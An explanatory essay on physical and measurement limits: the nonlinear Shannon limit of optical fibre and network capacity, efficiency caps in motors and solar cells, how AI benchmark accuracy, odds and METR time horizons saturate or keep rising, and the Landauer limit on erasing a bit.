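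The receiver for one channel usually has no access to the data on the other channels, so it can't calculate the disturbance they cause and has to treat it as noise. This noise comes from three light waves multiplying together, so its power grows with the cube of the signal power. Doubling the power of every channel multiplies the noise power by eight.

### The best power

The Gaussian-noise model, which engineers use to plan fibre links, treats the Kerr disturbance as random noise added to the amplifiers' noise:

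SNR = P ÷ (N + ηP³)

P is the power of each channel, N is the amplifier noise within the channel, and η measures how strongly the link converts signal into Kerr noise. (This η is unrelated to the one used for bits per second per hertz on radio links.) Poggiolini, Bosco and colleagues (2012) give the full derivation in *A Detailed Analytical Derivation of the GN Model of Non-Linear Interference*. In *A generalized GN-model closed-form formula*, Poggiolini (2018) calls the GN model possibly the most widely used of its kind in industry and traces the approach back to 1994.

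The model works because different wavelengths travel through glass at different speeds. Bits in neighbouring channels therefore slide past each other, so many bits slightly disturb each one, and the sum of these small random disturbances looks like ordinary noise.

To find the best power, turn the formula upside down:

1/SNR = N/P + ηP²

The first term falls as the power rises, and the second grows. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −N/P² + 2ηP, is zero, which gives

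P³ = N/(2η)

At this power the Kerr noise ηP³ is exactly half the amplifier noise, so SNR = 2P/(3N).

Take a link of 25 spans, each 80 km long, with 88 channels spaced 50 gigahertz apart. Reasonable values for ordinary fibre are 0.8 microwatts of amplifier noise per span and an η of 700 per square watt per span. If the noise from each span simply adds up, the whole link has N = 20 microwatts and η = 17,500 per square watt. The best power is then

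P = (0.00002 ÷ 35,000)^(1/3) = 0.00083 watts, or 0.83 milliwatts

and the SNR is 0.83 ÷ (1.5 × 0.02) = 27.7. Shannon's formula gives log₂(1 + 27.7) = 4.84 bits per second per hertz. Light has two polarisations (directions in which its field can vibrate), and each can carry its own data, so the total is 9.7. The 88 channels occupy 4.4 terahertz and could together carry about 43 terabits per second (Tbit/s).

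| Power per channel | Kerr noise | SNR | Bits per second per hertz | Same, without the Kerr effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mW | 0.14 µW | 9.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.4 mW | 1.1 µW | 18.9 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| 0.83 mW | 10 µW | 27.7 | 9.7 | 10.8 |
| 1.6 mW | 72 µW | 17.5 | 8.4 | 12.7 |
| 3.2 mW | 573 µW | 5.4 | 5.4 | 14.7 |

Doubling the distance doubles both N and η, so the best power stays the same and the SNR halves. This reduces the capacity by almost 2 bits per second per hertz. At 4,000 km the example link would carry 7.8 bits per second per hertz instead of 9.7.

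Better glass helps only a little, because the best SNR grows with the cube root of 1/η. Halving η raises the best SNR by 26%, which adds about 0.3 bits per second per hertz in each polarisation.

### What the nonlinear Shannon limit covers

The idea that capacity peaks at some power became prominent with *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications*, by two Bell Labs physicists, Mitra and Stark (2001). They treated the neighbouring channels as a random disturbance and calculated a data rate that the fibre could certainly support. This rate rises with power, peaks at several bits per second per hertz, and then falls. Their formula for the best power is the same as the one above, with η written as 1/I₀². In their 100-channel example, the intensity I₀ at which Kerr effects become dominant is 32 milliwatts. Commercial systems at the time sent data by switching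 the light on and off, which limited them to 1 bit per second per hertz, so they still seemed to be some way below the peak.

Their curve is a lower bound on the fibre's capacity. Under the usual definition, the true capacity can't fall as the power limit rises, because a sender can always use less than the limit, though they argued that it does fall at high power. The fall in the table only shows what happens when every channel runs at too high a power and every receiver treats the other channels as noise.

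*Capacity Limits of Optical Fiber Networks* (Essiambre, Kramer and colleagues, 2010) gave a much more detailed method for estimating the limit. The method covers the formats that real systems use, such as grids and concentric rings of signal points. Essiambre, Foschini and colleagues had estimated the limit earlier in *Capacity limits of information transport in fiber-optic networks*. They called their estimate conservative, and it was well above what record experiments had achieved at the time.

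These estimates apply to networks that route each wavelength separately. There, a neighbouring channel may have joined the fibre partway along and may leave before the end, so a receiver can't use that channel's data to undo the disturbance it causes. The receiver can correct only for its own channel, for example by digital backpropagation, in which a computer simulates the signal travelling back through the fibre in many small steps. The 2008 version of the calculation also assumed ideal amplification along the whole fibre (Essiambre (2008), in *The Capacity of fiber optic communication systems*).

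The nonlinear Shannon limit therefore applies only to systems with separate wavelengths, signals that resemble random noise, and receivers that treat other channels as noise. A better receiver can exceed it. Bennett's slides describe it bluntly: "It's not a limit, and Shannon was not involved". Lavery, Maher and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands* that experiments had already exceeded the early estimates by compensating for Kerr distortion at the receiver.

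Gerhard Kramer, Mansoor Yousefi and Frank Kschischang proved an upper bound in *Upper Bound on the Capacity of a Cascade of Nonlinear and Noisy Channels* (2015). They showed that the Kerr effect can't raise a fibre's capacity above that of a link without the Kerr effect and with the same amplifier noise. The last column of the table gives this upper bound. It depends on how one measures bandwidth, because the Kerr effect widens the spectrum of the light as it travels. If the example link may use up to 3.2 milliwatts per channel, its capacity is between 9.7 and 14.7 bits per second per hertz, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds widens as the permitted power grows.

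Researchers have narrowed this gap mostly by raising the lower bound. Part of the Kerr noise is a slowly changing phase rotation, which a receiver can track and partly remove. In *New Bounds on the Capacity of Fiber-Optics Communications* (2013), this raised the peak by about 0.7 bits per second per hertz in each polarisation. According to Civelli's *Signal design and processing toward the nonlinear fiber channel limits* (2026), Marco Secondini and colleagues published a higher lower bound in 2022, using signals chosen because they cause less distortion.

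The capacity of optical fibre is still unknown. *The Asymptotic Capacity of the Optical Fiber* (2016) reports that nobody had worked out the information theory of the full fibre model, or even solved the simplified case without dispersion (different wavelengths travelling at different speeds). The paper also reports that interactions between signals are not a fundamental obstacle in a noiseless fibre if the sender encodes the data in a suitable mathematical form, so interactions between signal and noise matter more. Theorists are still deriving new bounds, as in *Capacity Bounds for Optical Interference Channels Subject to Average Power Constraints* (2026).

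### The limit set by light itself

Even a fibre without Kerr effects or amplifier noise would have a finite capacity at a given power, because light arrives as photons at random moments. This randomness, called shot noise, gives a data rate of at most

C = B × log₂(1 + P ÷ (hνB))

where hν is the energy of one photon and B counts both polarisations. Lavery and colleagues compared this with a 2012 experiment that sent 102.3 Tbit/s over 240 km. For the same power spread over 15 terahertz, the formula allows 393 Tbit/s, a remaining gain factor of less than 4.

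The practical ceiling for one single-mode fibre (the ordinary long-distance kind, whose core carries light along a single path) is estimated at about 1 petabit per second (Pbit/s), or 1,000 Tbit/s. Reaching it would take the fibre's full usable bandwidth of about 50 terahertz and only about 10 milliwatts of received light. Ten times that rate would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ watts, about a twentieth of the Sun's output. The fibre would fail at far lower power, because intense light heats small defects until they destroy the glass.

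The formula assumes an ordinary receiver. The best receiver that quantum physics allows would add at most about 1.44 bits per second per hertz, according to *Ultimate capacity limit of a multi-span link with phase-insensitive amplification* (2021).

### The capacity crunch

In 2009 Andrew Chraplyvy of Bell Labs gave a talk called "The Coming Capacity Crunch" at a European optics conference. He argued that data traffic was growing by nearly 40% a year while the data rate of a single fibre was approaching the nonlinear Shannon limit. Essiambre and Tkach reported in *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (2012) that the capacity of a fibre had risen 10,000-fold in three decades but only 10-fold in the last of those decades. They expected traffic to grow another 100-fold within a decade, leading to a shortage.

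The forecast of 100-fold growth in a decade implies 58% a year. *Performance limits in optical communications due to fiber nonlinearity* gives a long-run rate of 40% a year, at which traffic would grow 29-fold in a decade, so the forecast depended heavily on a recent burst of growth. Better signals alone could not have provided even a 29-fold increase.

Some of the growth came from coherent detection, which companies brought to market around 2010. Earlier systems switched the light on and off, while coherent receivers measure its phase and amplitude, so each symbol can carry several bits. The typical result was 100 Gbit/s on each of 80 wavelengths, or 8 Tbit/s per fibre, according to an article in Communications of the ACM from about 2016. Packing the channels more tightly could raise this to about 12 Tbit/s. Later modems increased the number of bits per symbol in each polarisation from 2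 to 4 and then 6.

Engineers next turned to shaping, which telephone modems had used in the 1990s to recover part of the power that a square grid of signals wastes. Civelli found that on most long links, shaping doesn't in practice provide the reduction in Kerr noise that engineers had also hoped for. The receiver already removes the part of this noise that shaping would reduce when it tracks slow changes in phase to correct for its own laser.

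Laser Focus World's *Fiber bandwidth pushes closer to nonlinear Shannon limit* (2019) reported 6.21 bits per second per hertz in a long-distance experiment and an estimated 26.2 Tbit/s for each fibre of a transatlantic cable. For a link of 6,600 km, roughly the length of such a cable, the formula above gives 6.5 bits per second per hertz. The comparison is rough because undersea cables use better fibre and more closely spaced amplifiers than the example link.

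Further growth had to come from elsewhere. Nokia's *Meeting the demand for optical bandwidth over the next decade* expects little or no further gain in bits per hertz and gives the formula for what remains:

capacity ≈ paths × bandwidth × polarisations × log₂(1 + SNR)

Capacity grows in direct proportion to bandwidth and to the number of paths, but only logarithmically with the SNR, and the number of polarisations is fixed at two. Operators have added the L band, a range of slightly longer wavelengths that roughly doubles the usable spectrum, and have put more fibres into use. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier* (2013), a planning study for American physics research, predicted this move to parallel wavelengths and fibres and warned that it would affect costs.

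The data rate of a single band in a single fibre levelled off, as forecasters had predicted. The shortage they expected didn't follow, partly because companies had laid far too much fibre during the boom around 2000, and operators could start using the spare strands as needed.

### How close working networks run

Equipment makers say their best modems are nearly at the limit. ISE Magazine's *In the Shadow of Shannon* puts Infinera's ICE6 modem 1 to 2 dB from it, and Ciena's *800G Technology* gives 1.5 dB for the best commercial technology. On the example link, a modem 1.5 dB short of the limit would carry 8.7 bits per second per hertz instead of 9.7, so a perfect modem would carry about 11% more. ISE Magazine estimates a larger remaining gain, of at most 30–40%, which is plausible only on links with a much lower SNR, where each decibel raises capacity by a larger percentage.

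These figures come from the vendors and mostly measure how far the modem is from the ordinary Shannon limit at the link's SNR. Kim Roberts of Ciena, interviewed in Gazettabyte's *How DSP smarts continue to improve optical transport*, distinguishes this limit from the theoretical limits on nonlinear fibre, which he considers still far away. Ciena's latest modem improved bits per hertz by 15%.

Working networks have more room to improve than the modem figures suggest, because operators rarely get the best SNR from their fibre. Kataria, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Tune Optical WANs*, built a Gaussian-noise model of the route from New York City through Albany to Syracuse on NYSERNet, a research network in New York State. Staff usually set amplifiers by experience, and changing one affects all those after it. The researchers used a computer to search for better settings in the model,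 then applied them to the live network. The SNR of one wavelength rose by about 2 dB, as much as the gap between the best modems and the limit.

That wavelength carries a fixed 200 gigabits per second, so a better signal gives it a larger safety margin but no extra data. Using the margin to carry more data requires modems that can change speed. In *RADWAN*, Singh, Ghobadi and colleagues studied more than 2,000 links in a backbone network over three years and found that 64% of the 100-gigabit links could have carried at least 75 gigabits per second more.

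Bill Owens and Rachee Singh, who both worked on the New York research, also examined the gap between theory and practice with Devraj in *The Reality of Chasing Shannon's Limit in Optical Wide-Area Networks* (2025). Devraj, Owens and colleagues report in *HEDGE* that faster signal formats, which leave a thinner margin, make individual wavelengths more likely to fail temporarily while others on the same fibre keep working. The capacity between data centres then fluctuates, which disrupts the software that routes traffic.

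### Records in wider bands and more cores

Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) took part in the recent records for both single-core and multi-core fibre:

| Year | Fibre | Distance | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Standard single-mode, one core | 50 km | 402 Tbit/s |
| 2025 | 19 cores, standard outer diameter | 1,808 km | 1,020 Tbit/s |

The 2024 experiment used 37.6 terahertz of bandwidth, more than eight times as much as the example link, at 10.7 bits per second per hertz. The 1 Pbit/s ceiling that Lavery and colleagues calculated is 2.5 times the rate it achieved. In October 2025 a NICT team reported 430 Tbit/s in another standard type of single-core fibre, using nearly 20% less bandwidth than the 2024 experiment (NICT (2025)). The intended uses of this method are city networks and links between data centres.

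NICT and the cable maker Sumitomo Electric achieved the 1.02 Pbit/s result in 2025. Their fibre is 0.125 mm thick, the same as an ordinary one, but has 19 light-carrying cores instead of one. The cores are so close together that light leaks between them, and the receiver separates the mixed signals the way a radio with several antennas does. Each core carried about 54 Tbit/s, which a single-core fibre could also carry over that distance using two wavelength bands. The extra capacity comes from the additional cores, so the record doesn't break the nonlinear Shannon limit.

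### Hollow-core fibre

In a hollow-core fibre, thin glass walls confine the light so that nearly all of it travels through air or another gas. This makes the Kerr effect about 1,000 times weaker than in a solid glass core. Since η is proportional to the square of the Kerr effect's strength, it falls by a factor of about a million, and the best power rises about 100-fold.

The example link would then reach 22.9 bits per second per hertz, 2.4 times as much as in ordinary glass. It would need 83 milliwatts per channel, or more than 7 watts in total, far more than the amplifiers on ordinary links deliver. Modem noise would also become the main limit, so in practice amplifiers and modems would set the data rate instead of the Kerr effect.

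Around 2016, David Richardson of the University of Southampton told Communications of the ACM that hollow-core fibres might triple performance, but only in "the dim and distant future", because they lost about ten times as much light as ordinary fibre. In 2025 a team from Southampton and Microsoft reported in Nature Photonics a hollow-core fibre that loses 0.091 dB per kilometre, compared with about 0.14 for the best glass-core fibres. A signal could travel 176 km in the new fibre before it weakened as much as it does in 80 km of ordinary fibre. Light also travels about 45% faster in it, which matters to banks and data centres. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would install 15,000 km of hollow-core fibre within two years.

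### Whether parallel paths lower the cost per bit

The same amount of light carries more data when it is split between two fibres than when it all goes into one. If the example link divides its 0.83 milliwatts per channel between two fibres, the pair carries 17.4 bits per second per hertz, 80% more than one fibre with all the light. This matters most under the sea, where the amplifiers get all their electricity through the cable from the shore.

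But a second fibre also needs its own amplifiers and modems, so the cost of equipment per bit hardly changes. Using two identical fibres doubles both performance and energy use. By contrast, Andrew Ellis of Aston University told Communications of the ACM that each new generation of equipment had quadrupled performance while only doubling energy use.

Parallel paths lower the cost per bit only if they share something expensive. Laying a cable costs about the same whether it holds 50 fibres or 500, so extra fibres are cheap in a new cable but expensive where an old one is full. Multi-core fibre could also share amplifiers, but it needs new connectors and splicing, and in 2016 it was unclear whether it would cost less than separate fibres. Bennett said then that operators would consider installing new fibre only as a last resort. According to Gazettabyte's *ECOC 2025 industry reflections*, suppliers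 at Europe's main optics conference that year were instead fitting more ordinary fibres into the same space, and amplifier stations were moving from about 100 fibres per rack to about 1,000.

Modems are also getting cheaper. The market for optical transport equipment grew by 24% in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments of coherent wavelengths rose by nearly 70% in a year, according to figures from the market research firm Dell'Oro reported in IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*. Spending per wavelength therefore fell by roughly a quarter, although the market total also includes other equipment. The Shannon limit does not apply to a modem's size or power consumption, as an engineer working on undersea cables pointed out in *Increasing optical fiber capacity and channel data rates in submarine communication cables* (2021).

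## Capped ratios and open-ended measures of performance

An operator whose modems are nearly at the Shannon limit can still light more fibres, so the network's total traffic can keep growing even as the data carried per hertz levels off.

Motors follow the same pattern. Their efficiency can't exceed 100%, but their power has no built-in maximum. ABB's record motors became 27% more powerful between 2017 and 2025, while their efficiency barely changed. Once efficiency is near its limit, output can grow only about as fast as input, so doubling the mechanical power from a 99% efficient motor takes about twice the electricity. Output can keep growing as long as the input is affordable.

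Four of the technologies described so far have these remaining gain factors:

| Technology | Record | Theoretical bound | Remaining gain factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large electric motor | 99.13% | 100% | 1.009 |
| Silicon solar cell | 28.29% | 29.4% | 1.04 |
| Perovskite–silicon tandem cell | 35.5% | 43% | 1.21 |
| Gas power plant | 64.18% | 84.6% | 1.32 |

The bound for the gas plant is the simple Carnot limit.

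### Solar power since 2000

Silicon cells have gained little efficiency in a quarter of a century, yet solar power has gone from a curiosity to a major source of electricity. These are round figures, with prices adjusted for inflation:

| Year | Best silicon cell | Typical new panel | Panel price per watt | World capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 25% | 13% | $6 | 1 GW |
| 2010 | 25% | 15% | $2.50 | 40 GW |
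| 2024 | 27.3% | 22% | $0.30 | 1,900 GW |

World solar capacity passed 2,000 gigawatts in 2025. Counts differ by several hundred gigawatts because some agencies add up the panels' ratings and others count the power that can reach the grid. Prices also vary, and Chinese factories have sold panels for as little as $0.10 a watt.

Between 2000 and 2024, commercial solar panels caught up with the laboratory, which raised their output per square metre by a factor of 1.7. Their price per watt fell by a factor of 20. In 2000, a square metre of panel at 13% efficiency produced 130 watts in full sun and cost about $780. In 2024, a square metre produced 220 watts and cost about $66. Most of the fall in price per watt therefore came from making each square metre about 12 times cheaper, through larger factories, cheaper purified silicon and thinner wafers. Manufacturers now use about 2 grams of silicon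 per watt, down from about 16 two decades ago.

A perfect silicon cell would lower the price per watt by only about another 4% if the panel cost the same. Glass, metal and labour set a floor on the price, but that floor has little to do with the Shockley–Queisser calculation. Installed capacity also has a physical limit, but it is remote. The world's panels deliver about 0.3 terawatts on average, while roughly 90,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface.

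### Which measures of AI have a maximum

Some common measures of AI resemble efficiency and others resemble installed capacity:

| Measure | Best possible value |
|---|---|
| Prediction loss | the entropy rate of the text |
| Benchmark accuracy | 100%, or less if some recorded answers are wrong |
| Task time horizon | no built-in maximum |
| Effective compute | no built-in maximum |

Prediction loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a test's questions that a model answers correctly. The task time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms.

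Companies use both sorts of measure to track progress. *AI #196*, a newsletter by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models has improved over time and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity is e raised to the prediction loss in nats, so a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, as if the model were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Prediction loss has a floor, so perplexity does too, and its improvement must eventually slow even if models keep getting more useful.

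### Accuracy and odds

Accuracy also has to slow down near its maximum. One way to see past this is to convert it to odds:

odds = accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

A model that gets 80% of questions right has odds of 4, or four right answers for each wrong one. Suppose a model's odds quadruple every year:

| Year | Odds | Accuracy | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 5.9% | – |
| 1 | 1/4 | 20% | 14 |
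| 2 | 1 | 50% | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 80% | 30 |
| 4 | 16 | 94.1% | 14 |
| 5 | 64 | 98.5% | 4 |
| 6 | 256 | 99.6% | 1 |

On a plot of accuracy, the model's progress seems to speed up and then stall in year 4, but the same results form a straight line when plotted as odds on a logarithmic scale. Near 100% accuracy, quadrupling the odds cuts the errors to about a quarter, so tracking the odds is much like measuring a converter's waste heat instead of its efficiency.

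Item response theory, a method from educational testing, provides some theoretical support for the conversion. It assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, and that each fixed step in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor.

Measuring improvement by odds instead of percentage points can change which of two gains looks larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both gains are about 22 percentage points, but the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones.

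The conversion is much less reliable at the very top. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the tier, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for a still newer model, and OpenAI therefore describes the tier as saturated.

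The odds rose fourfold between the first two scores and 80-fold between the second and the third. Epoch corrected the problem set before the third score, so the corrections may account for part of the second increase. The set also has fewer than 50 problems. With 43 problems, a model has odds of about 20 if it misses two, 42 if it misses one, and infinity if it misses none. If some of the recorded answers are wrong, even a perfect model scores below 100%, and the odds level off too.

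### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known series of time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time for each task. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human time, and the agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

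That curve is a straight line when plotted as the logarithm of the odds against the logarithm of the task's length, or equivalently

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the agent completes 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its success rate on one-hour tasks has little room left to improve, but h can keep rising.

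The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and agents usually finish them much faster than people do. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than a colleague who knows it well.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4) for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66) for the model's successor, which came out two and a half months later. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

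The interval widened because METR was running out of tasks that the models failed. When an agent completes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success curve crosses 50%. In January, METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its progress report for February (METR, 2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

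Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are also getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks, and the time horizon on tasks that a computer can check is still growing exponentially. Longer tasks make measurement expensive, because each human attempt at a task that takes a professional a month costs a month's pay.

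### When a score goes flat

A model far better than GPT-6 Astra could gain only about two points on Tier 4, so a flat score there does not show that progress has stopped.

ARC-AGI-3 results can keep improving in cost and number of moves after a model's score is close to its maximum. The test puts a model in unfamiliar games, and it has to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. The second score can't rise much further, but the cost and the number of moves can still fall, although Astra already used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

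The same results show how much a score depends on how it is measured. An observer who saw only the standard harness score of 62.7% might have taken it as Astra's limit.

A curve can also flatten well below 100% without indicating a general limit. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and counted the problems it solved at least once. The count rose ever more slowly and seemed likely to stop below 50%. Across all runs, the models Epoch had tried had together solved 57%, and Epoch guessed that endless repetition would leave them below 70%. That estimate covered only those models, and later ones have since solved nearly all of the benchmark's harder Tier 4 problems. A plateau is stronger evidence of a real slowdown if several new generations of models fail to raise it despite costing more, on a test whose answer key has few errors.

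### When a measure keeps rising

The opposite inference, that progress continues because an open-ended measure is still rising, depends on what a step on the scale means. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI works like temperature, where each extra degree is the same increase in how hot something is. Scores can rank models without showing how much better one is than another.

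Equal ratios between time horizons do not always represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship is close to linear, so the recent doublings are easier to compare with one another than with the early ones.

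METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats uncertainty about how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of growth if they double every four months. The doubling time could also change if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

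Some of the highest published values are estimates rather than measurements. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship between index scores and horizons still holds beyond the range METR could test.

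Naam compares such estimates with records of real work inside AI companies. In these records, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raises OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from METR's use of people new to a project, which Naam says may account for up to a factor of ten. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI's success rates do show progress on real tasks, so the data contradict only the level and speed of the forecasts.

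AI is improving less clearly at work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now rate "borderline above the bar", though, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

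An open-ended measure can also rise because someone is spending more. Naam reports that METR estimates Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and that METR thinks AI-assisted research probably caused most of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. This spending has no maximum, and it would rise in the same way if the agents wasted the money. OpenAI has better evidence that the money isn't wasted from a survey in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

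## The Landauer limit on erasing a bit

The computers that run AI turn nearly all their electricity into heat. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed a minimum for one part of that heat, now called the Landauer limit. Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Today's AI chips are still many orders of magnitude above this limit.

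### One particle in two wells

The simplest memory is a particle that can sit in either of two wells with a barrier between them. The left well means 0 and the right well means 1. Collisions with surrounding molecules give the particle energies of around kT, so it stays in its well if the barrier is many times higher than kT.

Erasing the bit means moving the particle to the right-hand well, whichever well it started in. One way is to lower the barrier, tilt the wells so that the particle drifts to the right, raise the barrier again and remove the tilt. The same steps must work for both starting positions, because the machine has no record of where the particle started.

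The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W. Before the erasure the memory has two such states and an entropy of k ln 2. Afterwards it has one state and an entropy of zero. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q gives them Q/T, so

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

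The minimum heat depends on the probabilities of the memory's states, not on its material. *Quantum Thermodynamics*, a 2015 review, gives the general rule that erasing a memory releases heat of at least kT times its entropy in nats. A bit that is 1 nine times out of ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so erasing it can release as little as 47% of the minimum for a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.

### Operations that the limit does not cover

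*The physics of forgetting* points out that copying a bit into a blank memory can be reversible and waste no energy, because the original still shows what the copy contains. But if the memory holds old data, the machine has to erase that first.

The limit also doesn't apply to an operation whose inputs can be recovered from its outputs. A NOT gate is an example, because flipping its output gives back the input. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so its inputs can't always be recovered. If the inputs are random, they carry two bits of information, but the output carries only 0.81 bits. A machine that then discards the inputs loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 1.19 × kT ln 2 of heat.

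In 2016 Miquel López-Suárez, Igor Neri and Luca Gammaitoni operated an OR gate, built from a tiny cantilever, that released much less heat than kT ln 2. The input voltages stayed in place while the gate worked, so the usual interpretation is that it had not yet erased anything.

### Measuring the heat

The heat from one erasure is so small that nobody measured it for half a century. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer’s principle linking information and thermodynamics*, used a glass bead 2 micrometres across in water. A laser beam jumped between two points 10,000 times a second, creating two wells 0.9 micrometres apart. At full power the barrier between the wells was more than 8kT high, so the bead would have crossed it by chance only about once in 50 minutes.

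To erase the bit, they reduced the laser power over one second until the barrier was 2.2kT high. They then moved the water cell so that the water's drag pushed the bead towards the chosen well, and restored the barrier. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second, and they calculated the heat by multiplying the force by the distance the bead moved.

Some individual erasures released less than kT ln 2, and some absorbed heat. The average over more than 600 cycles approached the limit from above as the push became slower. The team counted only heat from the push, reasoning that they had changed the barrier slowly enough to waste no energy.

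Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided measuring such tiny amounts of heat. A computer simulated the wells by tracking a particle in water and applying an electric force equal to the force a real well would have exerted, so the experimenters could calculate the work directly. They confirmed that erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work. *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) describes a later version of the experiment that measured work and heat in the same erasures.

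Glass beads are poor computer memories, so another group tested nanomagnets, which store a bit in the direction of their magnetisation. To erase the bit, one magnetic field lowers the barrier between the two directions and a second sets the final direction. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) presents the result as confirmation of the limit in a potentially practical device.

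### Speed, reliability and temperature

Faster erasure releases more heat. Bérut and colleagues found that for slow pushes lasting a time τ, the average heat follows

Q = kT ln 2 + B/τ

where B is a constant. Friction explains the second term. Moving an object twice as fast through water doubles the drag over the same distance, and so doubles the heat. By Stokes's law, dragging their bead 0.9 micrometres in 25 seconds releases about 0.15kT, a fifth of the Landauer limit. Doing it in 2.5 seconds releases 1.5kT, twice the limit.

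Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, recovered the limit from fast erasures using a version of the Jarzynski equality. Under this theorem, the average of e^(−W/kT) over many repeated runs, where W is the work done in each run, depends on the starting and final conditions but not on the speed.

Erasures that sometimes fail can release less heat. If a fraction r of them succeed, the minimum is kT × [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]:

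| Erasures that succeed | Least heat, as a share of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 75% | 19% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 71% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% |

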